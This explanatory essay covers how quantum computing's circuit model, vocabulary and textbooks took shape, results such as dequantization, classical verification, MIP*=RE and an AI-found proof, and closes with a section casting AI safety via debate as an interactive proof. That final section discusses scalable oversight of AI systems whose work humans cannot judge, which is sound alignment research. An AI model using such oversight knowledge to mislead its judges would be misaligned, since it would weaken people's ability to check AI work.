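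Physicists had to learn unfamiliar terms as well. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* says that physicists used to think NP stood for "Non Polynomial", while computer scientists had no idea what a Hamiltonian was (it is the operator that determines how a quantum system changes). Physicists' notation did not always prevail, either. Physicists traditionally write σₓ for the NOT gate, but Mermin notes that quantum computer scientists prefer X.

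### The campaign for "Qbit"

Mermin accepted the brackets but objected to the spelling of "qubit". In his 2002 paper he complained that it breaks the English rule that a vowel follows "qu". He proposed "Qbit" for the quantum system and "Cbit" for its ordinary counterpart, after Dirac's terms "q-number" and "c-number". More seriously, people use "bit" both for a number that is 0 or 1 and for the device that stores it, and Mermin wanted to keep the word for the number. Even then, he thought it was probably too late to change the terms.

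He used the new spelling anyway in his textbook, *Quantum Computer Science* (2007). Reviewers praised the book but not the spelling. Aaronson said one might as well spell "quark" as "Qork", since a language consists of shared conventions, often irrational ones, that nobody can change unilaterally. Terhal (2008), in a review also titled *Quantum Computer Science*, conceded that "Qbit" might be the better term but doubted that any one person could impose it. She thought it could catch on if the book became standard and generations of undergraduates grew up with it.

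In *Two bits on qubits*, a letter to Physics Today, Bacon (2008) defended the pun on "cubit", an ancient unit of length. Mermin (2008), replying under the same title, agreed that the pun had made the word successful and admitted that correcting a whole community's spelling might be quixotic. In 2015 Preskill told Mermin on Quantum Frontiers to give up because he had lost.

Mermin's terms make a useful distinction that "qubit" blurs, but a shared word was more useful than the best one, because a newcomer who learned his terms would have had to translate every other paper in the field.

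### A textbook for three disciplines

Nielsen and Chuang published their textbook in 2000. They explain in the preface that newcomers found it hard to get an overview of the field because it was moving so fast and drew on so many disciplines. They wrote for anyone with the background of a beginning graduate student in physics, mathematics or computer science.

The book therefore has two introductions. Chapter 2 teaches quantum mechanics in 60 pages, starting with linear algebra, and chapter 3 teaches computer science in 51 pages, including Turing machines, Boolean circuits and complexity classes. (These page counts are from the 2010 edition, which was not substantially revised, according to Nielsen's *10th anniversary edition of quantum computation and quantum information*.) Physicists can skim chapter 2, and computer scientists can skim chapter 3. Chapter 4 then defines quantum circuits,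 and the chapters on algorithms build on it. Only one of the twelve chapters is about hardware.

The book also has 598 exercises, most of which should take a few minutes. The authors advise anyone who struggles with many of them to review the key concepts. Someone studying alone can use the exercises to check whether they have understood the rules. The longer problems at the ends of chapters include a few that were still unsolved when the book went to press.

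Most of the credits and history are in a separate section at the end of each chapter, so a reader can learn a result without following how people arrived at it. The exception is the opening chapter, which covers the field's history four times, from the perspective of a physicist, then a computer scientist, an information theorist and a cryptographer.

Daniel James, who reviewed Nielsen and Chuang's textbook for Physics Today in 2001, predicted that it would become a standard text. By December 2024, Google Scholar listed more than 58,000 citations. But Lov Grover, who discovered the quantum search algorithm, recalled that one young researcher had dismissed the book as too elementary because it assumed that the reader didn't even know quantum mechanics.

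### Other ways in

Newcomers already had other texts. Fortnow sent readers curious about bras and kets to Preskill's 1998 lecture notes. Nielsen and Chuang also recommend the notes because they offer a somewhat different point of view. In an endorsement of Nielsen and Chuang's book, Charles Bennett wrote that it took a physics perspective and complemented Jozef Gruska's 1999 textbook, which took a computer science perspective. In 2002, Alexei Kitaev, Alexander Shen and Mikhail Vyalyi published a book that Terhal ranks beside Nielsen and Chuang's and calls more oriented toward computer science. By 2008 she counted more than 30 textbooks from the previous ten years, but thought only a few taught the subject instead of summarizing results.

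Yanofsky and Mannucci wrote *Quantum Computing for Computer Scientists* (2008) for a narrower audience. The book starts with complex numbers, uses almost no calculus and includes programming drills. They hoped to prepare readers for Nielsen and Chuang's textbook, which they called the field's bible.

| Text | Intended reader | Physics | Computer science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nielsen and Chuang (2000) | A beginning graduate student in any of the three disciplines | A full introductory chapter, and one on hardware | A full introductory chapter |
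| Fenner (2003) | A theoretical computer scientist | None | Assumes that the reader knows it |
| Mermin (2007) | A student with no background in physics | The rules for qubits, but nothing on building them | Little background, and no P, NP or BQP |
| Yanofsky and Mannucci (2008) | A second-year computer science student | Basic quantum theory, and a chapter on hardware | Later chapters match typical courses, such as algorithms and programming languages |

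An introduction that avoids physics can still leave out something an outsider needs. Aaronson notes that Mermin's book doesn't mention any provable limits on quantum computers. A reader could learn how Grover's algorithm works without learning that no algorithm can search a black box much faster. Terhal thinks a computer science student might miss the connection to the rest of the theory of computation.

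Books for narrow audiences were also still unusual. In *Quantum Computing Explained*, a review of another textbook, Whaley (2009) observes that most texts assumed some familiarity with quantum mechanics, and that writing for several communities is much harder than writing for one. *Quantum computing from a mathematical perspective* (2018) still offered help to mathematicians "taken aback by the language gap" between their field and those of computer science and quantum physics.

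### Did the textbook fix the vocabulary?

Some of the common terms were in print before Nielsen and Chuang's book. Yao used "quantum circuit" in a title in 1993, "qubit" had appeared by 1995, and Bernstein and Vazirani used "BQP" in their 1997 paper. Fortnow complained about Dirac's brackets a year before the book came out. The physicist Rainer Blatt credits the book with introducing a common language that a growing community now uses, but the dates don't support this if he means that the book established the terms.

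Nielsen and Chuang don't claim to have invented the language either. In their notation guide, they warn that some terms and symbols had more than one meaning in the field. H, for example, can mean the Hadamard gate or a Hamiltonian. Their Z gate reverses the sign of |1⟩, but some physicists would expect it to reverse the sign of |0⟩, because physicists often associate the positive sign with a system's higher-energy state, which they would naturally label 1. Nielsen and Chuang chose the version that follows the usual order of matrix rows and columns, and note that the whole community already used it. In the 2010 edition, they add that they were fortunate to be writing just after the field's fundamental questions had "crystallized out".

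The book collected the terms in one place and taught them to people from each discipline. DiVincenzo says that when a colleague asks him to explain an important point, he is relieved to remember that it is in the book and sends her there. But his praise and Blatt's are endorsements printed in the book itself, and citing the book doesn't show that someone learned the language from it. Aaronson had hoped that, with a single good textbook available, he could assume that everyone interested knew the basics. Seven years after the book came out, he wrote that he "couldn't have been more wrong", because there was far more confusion about the basics than before. The shared vocabulary helped researchers talk to one another, but it didn't stop other people from misunderstanding the subject.

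### What students learn from circuits

A few recent studies look at how students learn the circuit model. One of them, *Teaching quantum computing to computer science students* (Krötz, To and colleagues, 2025), describes a seven-day course in Munich in which graduate students write programs that simulate quantum circuits. The course represents a circuit as a text file. The first line gives the number of qubits, and each later line names a gate and the qubits it acts on. Students first write a simulator that stores every amplitude, then study three other methods, including one that needs far less memory but can handle only certain gates. The teachers avoided popular software such as IBM's Qiskit because it hides the individual gates.

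In 2023 and 2024, 28 students completed the course. They rated it 1.5 on average, where 1 is best and 5 is worst, and six of them went on to write successful theses on quantum computing. This suggests that computer scientists can do substantial work with the model after a short preparation. But the students had already passed an introductory lecture course, there was no comparison group, and good ratings don't prove that students learned more than they would have in another kind of course.

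*Can a CNOT Gate Affect the Control Qubit?* (2026) reports on interviews in which 29 students, nine of them studying computer science, thought aloud while solving problems. Many worked through the gates one at a time, which the study calls "playing quantum computer". The study describes this as the algorithmic thinking that computer science depends on, although it may look like plugging numbers into a formula. According to the study, it was sometimes the only way to solve a problem. At other times, students could have found the answer faster by thinking about what the gates do.

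The question in the study's title shows why both skills matter. A CNOT gate can change its control, although its definition suggests otherwise. The control stays the same if both qubits start as a definite 0 or 1. But if the control starts in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the target in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, the gate leaves the target alone and changes the control to (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A student can find this by multiplying out the four amplitudes. Mermin explains it more quickly by noting that Hadamard gates on both qubits, before and after a CNOT, make the control and target exchange roles.

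Students can also learn the common gates without learning the general rule. *From Research to Resources* (2025) found that most students in two classes could apply the NOT, Hadamard, CNOT and Toffoli gates, which they had used often, but did badly with S, which they had used less. S multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by i, so it is hardly more complicated than Z. Some of the weaker students couldn't apply S in any of the three notations they had learned, and none of the students chose matrices. They seem to have memorized what particular gates do, although the model defines every gate the same way.

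According to *Using Learning Analytics to Study Novice Learners' Work on Quantum Circuit Simulator* (2026), there is still little research on how students build circuits, and their classes mix physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers. In *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026) found that existing tests of quantum mechanics were largely unsuitable for these classes, because the new courses differ so much in content and notation. They developed a multiple-choice test using data from more than 700 students in over 50 courses. They surveyed instructors and considered only topics that at least 80% of those teaching introductory courses either covered and assessed or reviewed as prior knowledge. They still found no clear consensus on what such courses should teach. Researchers could use the test to compare students who learn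 only the circuit model with students who have taken quantum mechanics first.

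## What outsiders found, and where physics was still needed

In 2018 Ewin Tang, an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of Texas, and Urmila Mahadev, who worked in the computer science department at Berkeley, each settled an open question about quantum computers. Both relied on the rules for qubits and gates and very little other physics. Tang's result also drew attention to a resource requirement that people using the model had often left out.

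### Recommendations without a quantum computer

A recommendation system uses incomplete records of users' preferences to guess which products a user will like. The records form a matrix with a row for each of m users and a column for each of n products. If users fall into a few types, the full matrix is close to a matrix of low rank k, whose rows are all combinations of k patterns. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash found a quantum algorithm that makes a recommendation in time polynomial in k and log(mn). The best classical methods took time proportional to the size of the data, and Kerenidis and Prakash thought any classical method would have to.

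Tang set out to prove that a known quantum algorithm for recommendation systems was exponentially faster than any classical one, but found a classical algorithm that disproved this. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) gives an algorithm that does the same task in time polynomial in k and log(mn), where m is the number of users, n is the number of products, and k is the rank of the matrix used to approximate the users' preferences.

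The algorithm relies on the way Kerenidis and Prakash stored each row of their data, as a binary tree of sums of squares. For the row (1, 1, 3, 5), the squares are 1, 1, 9 and 25, the next level up holds 2 and 34, and the top holds 36. A quantum computer can use these sums to quickly prepare a state with amplitudes 1/6, 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6. But an ordinary computer can also walk down the tree at random. It goes right with probability 34/36 and then right again with probability 25/34, so it reaches the 5 with probability 25/36, the same probability as measuring the quantum state would give. For a row of a million products, the walk takes about 20 steps.

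Such samples are enough for much of linear algebra. To estimate the inner product of two vectors x and y, the computer draws a position i from the tree for x and calculates yᵢ‖x‖²/xᵢ. The average of this quantity is the inner product, and its standard deviation is at most ‖x‖‖y‖, however many entries the vectors have. Tang combined estimates like this with a 1998 method for finding a low-rank approximation from a small sample of rows.

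Tang's algorithm is much slower than the quantum one in other respects. Its running time grows with about the 12th power of a bound on the rank, so a bound of 10 contributes a factor of 10¹². Tang considers the algorithm infeasible to use directly, but it still shows that the quantum algorithm's advantage is not exponential.

It exposed an assumption about loading data. Many quantum machine learning algorithms start from a state |v⟩ that encodes a vector v, and their stated running times leave out the work of preparing that state. In the circuit model, qubits start in a definite string, so preparing |v⟩ takes gates, sometimes many. If only one of v's n entries is nonzero and its position is unknown, preparing |v⟩ and measuring it finds the position, so by the lower bound for black-box search, the preparation must take about √n queries. The rules of the circuit model count this work, but someone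 drawing a circuit diagram can leave it out by putting |v⟩ at the left-hand edge.

Tang therefore proposed that anyone who assumes fast state preparation should compare their algorithm with classical algorithms that have fast sampling. Other researchers applied the idea to more quantum algorithms, and *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) calls such results "dequantization". The quantum algorithms may keep a smaller advantage. For linear algebra, *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) puts the gap at a fourth power and finds that this is tight.

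### Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

If a quantum computer factors a number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying. For many other problems in BQP, nobody knows a similar check. In 2004 the physicist Daniel Gottesman asked whether an ordinary computer could verify any quantum computation by questioning the machine that performed it. This kind of exchange is called an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover to decide whether a claim is true. Researchers first solved easier versions in which the verifier has a small quantum computer or questions two entangled provers that can't communicate.

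Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) solved the original problem. The first step is to translate the computation into the local Hamiltonian problem, a quantum version of 3-SAT. A state of n qubits replaces the assignment of true and false, and its energy replaces the fraction of violated clauses. Some state has low energy if the answer to the computation is yes, and every state has high energy if it is no. A verifier can estimate the energy from measurements of each qubit, made either directly or after a Hadamard gate, so it needs only a prover that carries out these measurements honestly.

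To force the prover to do so, Mahadev used functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key, called a trapdoor. For a qubit that needs a Hadamard measurement, the verifier chooses a pair of functions f₀ and f₁ with the same set of outputs. For each output y, there is one input x₀ with f₀(x₀) = y and one input x₁ with f₁(x₁) = y. It is hard for the prover to find both x₀ and x₁ for the same y, but the verifier can find them with the trapdoor.

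1. The prover has a qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. It applies f₀ or f₁, depending on the qubit, to a superposition of all inputs. It then measures the output, gets some y and sends it to the verifier. The remaining state is a|0⟩|x₀⟩ + b|1⟩|x₁⟩.
2. In some rounds, the verifier asks the prover to measure everything directly, and checks that the reported input really gives y.
3. In the other rounds, the prover applies Hadamard gates to all these qubits and measures them. It reports a bit c for the original qubit and a string d for the rest.
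4. The verifier flips c if d and x₀ ⊕ x₁ both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. (The string x₀ ⊕ x₁ has a 1 wherever x₀ and x₁ differ.) The result is what a Hadamard measurement of the original qubit would have given.

For example, if x₀ = 0110 and x₁ = 1100, then x₀ ⊕ x₁ = 1010. If d = 1001, then d and x₀ ⊕ x₁ both have a 1 in just one position, so the verifier flips c. The prover can't work out whether the verifier will flip c, so it can't choose c to fake a particular result.

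For a qubit that needs a direct measurement, the verifier secretly uses a different pair of functions whose outputs don't overlap, so y alone reveals whether the qubit is 0 or 1. The prover can't tell the two kinds of function apart, so it doesn't know which measurement the verifier wants.

The protocol takes four messages, as *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) notes. It is secure only if quantum computers can't efficiently solve the learning with errors problem, which is to recover a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small error. This lattice problem is related to those for which Anthropic found a faster but still impractical quantum algorithm.

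Most of Mahadev's proof is cryptography. The part that draws on physics is the local Hamiltonian problem, which concerns the energies of systems whose parts interact a few at a time. Physicists had long studied these energies, and Alexei Kitaev had already restated the subject as a complexity problem in the 1990s, so Mahadev could use his theorem without working on any physical system.

### A game that no algorithm can evaluate

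The theorem MIP* = RE also came from a question about interactive proofs, but it had consequences for physics and pure mathematics. It concerns games in which a verifier sends questions to two players who can't communicate. In the simplest game, the verifier sends each player a random bit, and each player replies with a bit. They win if their replies are different when both received a 1, and the same otherwise.

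Two players who always answer 0 win three times out of four, and no plan without entanglement does better. To win every time, each player's reply to 0 would have to match both of the other player's replies. All four replies would then be equal, and the players would lose when both questions are 1. If the players share two entangled qubits and measure them in suitable ways, they win with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 85%. Physicists call the 75% limit a Bell inequality. Feynman's argument about photon detectors is similar.

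A game's entangled value is the best winning probability for entangled players. A computer can find better strategies by searching through ones that use more and more entanglement, but the search has no clear stopping point, because a strategy with more entanglement might be better still. The value of this small game is known, but that leaves open whether a computer can calculate the value of games in general.

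In *MIP\*=RE*, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved that no algorithm can even approximate the entangled value. They showed how to turn any Turing machine into a game. If the machine halts, the players can win with probability 1, or as close to that as they like. If it never halts, they can win with probability at most 1/2. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible.

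In the theorem's name, MIP* is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can decide by questioning entangled provers with unlimited computing power. RE is the class of problems for which a program can eventually confirm every yes answer, though it may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem is the standard example, since one can confirm that a machine halts by running it until it does.

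The proof depends on compressing games. It is easy to design a series of games in which game n can be won if the machine halts within n steps. Compression turns this into a new series in which game n covers 2ⁿ steps, although the verifier's work hardly grows. For n = 10, one round of compression goes from 10 steps to 1,024, and another goes to 2¹⁰²⁴. The verifier makes the players generate the questions for the longer game by measuring their own entangled qubits, and tests that they have done so honestly. Ji and colleagues then constructed a game that is its own compressed version, so it covers every number of steps at once.

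The result answered a question Boris Tsirelson had raised about the mathematics of separated laboratories. One description gives each laboratory its own state space and combines the spaces with a tensor product, as in the circuit model. The other uses a single space and requires only that the order of the two laboratories' measurements makes no difference. For finite-dimensional spaces the two descriptions are equivalent, and Tsirelson originally claimed that they always predict the same statistics, at least in the limit. If they did, a computer could find the value of a game by searching for better strategies in the first description and calculating upper limits from the second until the two numbers met. Since no algorithm can do this, the descriptions must differ. Ji and colleagues also described an explicit game that players can always win in the second description but can win at most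 half the time in the first.

Mathematicians had already shown that this would settle a problem that Alain Connes posed in 1976. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains that he asked whether any finite amount of information about certain infinite algebras of operators can be reproduced inside one particular, well-understood algebra, and the answer is no. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proved the counterpart of the theorem for Tsirelson's second description, where a program can eventually confirm every no answer rather than every yes answer.

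"MIP* = RE" has five authors who all work in computing departments, but they were not all outsiders, since Anand Natarajan's doctorate is in physics. The paper also builds on decades of work on Bell inequalities, though its proof uses linear algebra, error-correcting codes and Turing machines.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The algorithms with the largest quantum speedups, such as Shor's, rely on a promise that the input has a rare pattern. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis began asking whether such a promise is necessary. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2014), they turned this into a question about polynomials.

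Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n variables, whose value is between 0 and 1 whenever every variable is 0 or 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in p when that variable flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01, and x₁ and x₂ each have an influence of 0.02. The conjecture states that, however many variables there are, some variable always has influence at least (v/d)ᶜ, where v is the variance of p over random inputs and c is a constant.

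Beals and colleagues showed that a quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes after T queries is such a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial and repeat. The bits' influences add up to at most 2T, and reading a bit reduces the expected total by that bit's influence. So if there is always an influential bit to read, the polynomial soon becomes almost constant and the process ends. The computer can then estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes.

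Many experts on polynomials tried to prove the conjecture. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in *Quantum speedups need structure* (2019) but withdrew it within a month. The best bounds that held for all such polynomials were exponential in d.

On November 6, 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) released *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026). The paper explains that David Turturean chose the problem and built a system in which many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model searched for ideas, tested them and supervised one another. The system had a complete proof with c = 22 on the third day, and later improved c to 11 and then to 7.

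The proof assigns to each input a list of weights, one for each bit, called a fractional certificate. If two inputs give different values of p, the weights of the bits in which they differ must add up to at least the difference. Researchers already knew that a polynomial of degree d has certificates whose weights add up to at most about d². The system proved that any function with such cheap certificates must have an influential bit. For a function f with values 0 and 1, the largest influence is at least

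4 · E[1/cost, counting only inputs where f = 1] · E[1/cost, counting only inputs where f = 0],

where E is the average over all inputs and an input that isn't counted contributes 0. If f is simply the first bit, each certificate needs a weight of 1 on that bit and nothing else. The formula gives 4 · ½ · ½ = 1, which is exactly that bit's influence.

The proof assistant Lean checked both the main theorem and the original form of the conjecture. Human experts have also understood the argument. Blanc, Docter and colleagues published a simplified account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), on November 10. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder gave another proof the same day in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026). They had worked on the problem for four months with ChatGPT's help but lacked one ingredient, which a special case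 of the new inequality supplied.

The theorem rules out superpolynomial savings in queries for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, objected when a computer scientist announced on X that the "dream of quantum supremacy is dead". He replied that the theorem excludes only speedups that he and Ambainis had already guessed didn't exist. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, which needs a periodic function, or the simulation of molecules, which generally doesn't involve an oracle. It also doesn't cover random-oracle problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes-or-no answer. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found one of these with an exponential speedup.

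The classical simulation is also impractical. Turturean's bound is (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries, where T is the number of queries the quantum algorithm makes, ε is the error allowed and δ is the fraction of inputs on which the simulation may fail. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 7 × 10³⁴ queries.

The conjecture was unusually easy for outsiders to take up because it fits in a few lines and mentions neither physics nor quantum computers. Aaronson recalls that some people who worked on it barely cared about quantum computing. The same features suited an AI system, which could work on the problem without a laboratory and have a computer check the result. But the system also brought in several results from the literature before it found the proof, including an inequality in probability theory by David Reimer from 2000.

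OpenAI's systems have solved a related problem about two entangled players who can't always win a game. The problem is how fast their chance of winning every copy of the game falls as they play more copies at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls proving in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially. He left open whether it falls exponentially, and the AI has now proved that it does. About a month earlier, he had tried the problem on GPT 5.5 without much progress.

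### Two ideas that came from physics

People who knew only the circuit model might not have found some of its important algorithms and codes. One example is the quantum algorithm for evaluating a NAND tree. The input is N bits at the tips of a binary tree, each branching point takes the NAND of the two values above it, and the task is to find the value at the root. The best classical randomized algorithm reads about N^0.753 bits, which is about 33,000 for a million-bit input. Nobody had a better quantum algorithm until February 2007, when the physicists Edward Farhi and Jeffrey Goldstone and the mathematician Sam Gutmann found one that takes time proportional to √N, which is 1,000 for a million bits.

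They treated the tree as an obstacle in the path of a particle that hops along a line of points. The tree is attached to the middle of the line, and the input determines which of its tips have an extra point attached. The particle comes in from the left as a wave with energy close to zero. At zero energy, the wave's amplitude at a point in the tree divided by its amplitude at the next point down is either zero or infinite, and each of these ratios follows from the two above it by the NAND rule. The wave passes the tree if the root has one value and bounces back if it has the other. Its energy must be within about 1/√N of zero, so the wave has to be about √N points long and takes about √N time to pass.

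Physicists call this scattering and have used it for a century to study particles. The algorithm didn't consist of gates and separate queries, but the same month Andrew Childs, Richard Cleve, Stephen Jordan and David Yonge-Mallo converted it to ordinary queries with only a slight loss of speed. Others extended it to every formula built from AND, OR and NOT. Ben Reichardt and his colleagues then developed a general method that gives the smallest possible number of quantum queries for any yes-or-no function, up to a constant factor. The method is based on linear algebra, and students can now learn it without hearing about scattering.

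Kitaev's topological codes also drew on physics. Kitaev, who trained as a physicist, described a code in 1997 that was inspired by materials whose excitations behave like particles confined to a plane. The qubits sit on the edges of a grid drawn on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Each check involves only the four qubits around a point or a square of the grid. An error makes checks fail in pairs, and the failures act like two particles that further errors can move. If the particles meet again, they disappear. They damage the stored information only if their path has gone around the torus, which becomes less likely as the grid grows.

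Physics also helped show how well the code works. In 2002 Eric Dennis, Kitaev, Andrew Landahl and John Preskill found that the threshold for correcting errors corresponds to the temperature at which a certain disordered magnet loses its order. For the simplest kind of noise and perfect checks, this puts the threshold at about 11%. The surface code in Google's 2024 experiment is a flat version of Kitaev's code.

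In both cases, computer scientists could check and extend the result once somebody restated it in their terms. The original idea still came from people who knew how waves or materials behave.

### What gates leave out

Unlike an ideal gate, a gate on a real device varies slightly in what it does, takes time to run and may be limited to certain pairs of qubits.

On many devices, a gate can act only on neighboring qubits. If 50 qubits are in a row and a program needs a CNOT between the first and the last, the compiler has to swap states 48 times to bring them together. Each swap takes three CNOTs, which makes 144 extra gates. If each gate fails with probability 0.5%, the chance that all the extra gates work is only about 49%. Complexity theorists can ignore this overhead because it is polynomial and doesn't affect BQP, but it may ruin the program on a device without error correction.

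Timing matters because qubits decay even when no gate acts on them. A circuit diagram shows a waiting qubit only as a longer line. If a qubit keeps its state for 100 microseconds and a gate takes 50 nanoseconds, only about 2,000 gates can run in sequence before the state is lost. Two circuits that implement the same matrix can therefore give results of very different quality. According to Physics Today, properties such as a qubit's resonant frequency also drift slowly, so a control pulse that was right in the morning may be slightly wrong later. Firmware suppresses these drifts well, while error correction works better against random errors.

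Correlated errors are a more serious threat. Suppose a code stores a bit in three copies and takes a majority vote. If each copy fails independently with probability 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If a single event, such as a burst of radiation, also flips all three copies 0.1% of the time, the vote is wrong more than four times as often. Adding copies doesn't prevent these extra errors if the event flips the new copies too.

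In *Resource-Efficient Quantum Computing by Breaking Abstractions* (2020), Yunong Shi and colleagues argued that programmers should sometimes work below the level of gates. A compiler normally translates a program into standard gates, then each gate into a control pulse. Theirs combines several gates and finds one pulse for the whole group, which made programs about five times faster on average in their simulations. They also recommended using a third energy level that many physical qubits have. With it, a Toffoli gate with n control qubits needs no spare qubits and takes a number of steps proportional to log n, rather than to n as in comparable circuits limited to two levels.

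These methods require people who know the hardware. They help most while qubits are scarce and errors are frequent, because a factor of five may then determine whether a program works. Some programmers of ordinary computers also write code for a particular processor, but everyone else can still ignore the processor.

### Levin's and Kalai's doubts

Some critics, including Leonid Levin, a co-discoverer of NP-completeness, have questioned whether the circuit model describes anything that could exist. Levin points out that an equal superposition of 1,000 qubits has amplitudes of about 10⁻¹⁵¹, while no physical law has been confirmed to much more than a dozen decimal places. He sees no reason to trust quantum mechanics so far beyond that precision.

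The usual reply is that nobody has to set or measure individual amplitudes that precisely. Bernstein and Vazirani proved that a long computation needs only modest precision. Ordinary probabilities can be just as small. A particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, yet nobody doubts probability theory for that reason. The reply answers the worry about precision, but it assumes that quantum mechanics remains exactly linear for large entangled systems, which is part of what Levin doubts. In 2004 Aaronson asked skeptics to say where quantum mechanics fails by naming a property that separates the states physicists have already produced from those that Shor's algorithm needs. Such a failure would be a major discovery in physics.

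The mathematician Gil Kalai accepts quantum mechanics but doubts that engineers can ever reduce noise enough. He argues that a small noisy device has very little computing power, too little to reach the low error rates that error correction requires. He also expects errors in entangled qubits to be strongly correlated, which would undermine the assumptions of the threshold theorem. In a long public debate with Kalai in 2012, the physicist Aram Harrow replied that no known mechanism would produce such damaging correlations. In 2006 Dorit Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill had proved a threshold theorem that allows correlated noise, provided that the correlations weaken fast enough with distance.

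Kalai's claim is useful because experiments can test it. After Google announced in 2019 that its 53-qubit chip had outperformed classical computers on a sampling task, Kalai, Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham examined the data and questioned parts of the analysis. Error correction tests the claim more directly. If noise always stayed above the threshold, using larger blocks of qubits wouldn't reduce errors, but it did in experiments by Google and Quantinuum.

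These experiments are strong evidence against the view that error correction can't work at all. They don't yet test whether noise stays this manageable on a large machine, and the bursts Google saw show that some errors are correlated. Breaking current encryption with Shor's algorithm would take more than a thousand error-corrected qubits working together, far more than the minimum in the US Department of Energy's plan for 2028.

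## AI safety via debate: an alignment problem stated as an interactive proof

Urmila Mahadev's protocol lets an ordinary computer check the work of a quantum computer that it couldn't imitate. People who train AI systems have a similar problem when a system's work is too long or too difficult for them to judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker AI systems can use to supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge directly. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Among the main alignment proposals, debate is the closest in form to a complexity class.

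Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, did a doctorate in quantum computing with Umesh Vazirani before working on AI safety full-time. In a 2022 blog post, *OpenAI!*, Aaronson gives Christiano, his former student, much of the credit for bringing ideas from complexity theory into AI safety.

### What one untrusted prover can show

In an interactive proof, the verifier chooses its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare answers. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" answer this way, with a small chance of error, however powerful the prover is. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP equals PSPACE, building on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and two colleagues had found for counting problems.

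For example, suppose a prover claims that the formula "x or y" is true for all four assignments of true and false to x and y, when it is true for only three. The verifier rewrites the formula as the polynomial x + y − xy, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. It then asks the prover to add the polynomial's values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable. The correct reply is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. A prover who claims 4 must instead send a polynomial whose two values add up to 4, such as the constant 2. The verifier then picks a random number, say x = 7, and finds that the sum over y is 8, not 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false reply is unlikely to match the correct one at a number chosen at random from a large range. The verifier handles one variable per round, so with 100 variables it needs only about 100 rounds to check a count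 over 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

The verifier has to evaluate the formula at x = 7, and 7 is neither true nor false, so it needs the formula itself. Alignment researchers want to check claims that depend on human judgment, and nobody has a formula for human judgment. They can only ask people questions, as an algorithm queries an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that the proof of IP = PSPACE fails when the computation can query an arbitrary oracle, and that this led researchers to add a second prover.

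### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI players see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which player gave the most true, useful information. One player's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the players against each other, hoping that the best strategy is to be honest.

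To analyze the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the players unlimited computing power. A judge who answers alone can solve problems in P. If one player can offer a proof, the judge can solve problems in NP. If a second player can reply, the first wins when there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge agrees. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further statement adds a level, and a debate with polynomially many statements reaches PSPACE. The proof takes a few lines because, by a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written with alternating "there is" and "for every" quantifiers. The argument still works when the judge can query an oracle.

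In one of the paper's examples, two players debate how many primes there are in a range. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes in the range. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose the first player, Alice, claims there are 19. She has to split each disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her count for the whole range. The second player, Bob, then picks which half to dispute.

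| Disputed range | True count | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–63 | 18 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 7 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 3 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51 |

The judge has checked six additions and now tests one number, 51. Since 51 = 3 × 17, it isn't prime, and Alice loses. If Alice had started with 18 and given the correct counts, Bob would have had no half with a false count to pick. The number of rounds grows only with the number of digits, so a debate about all the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take 1,000 rounds.

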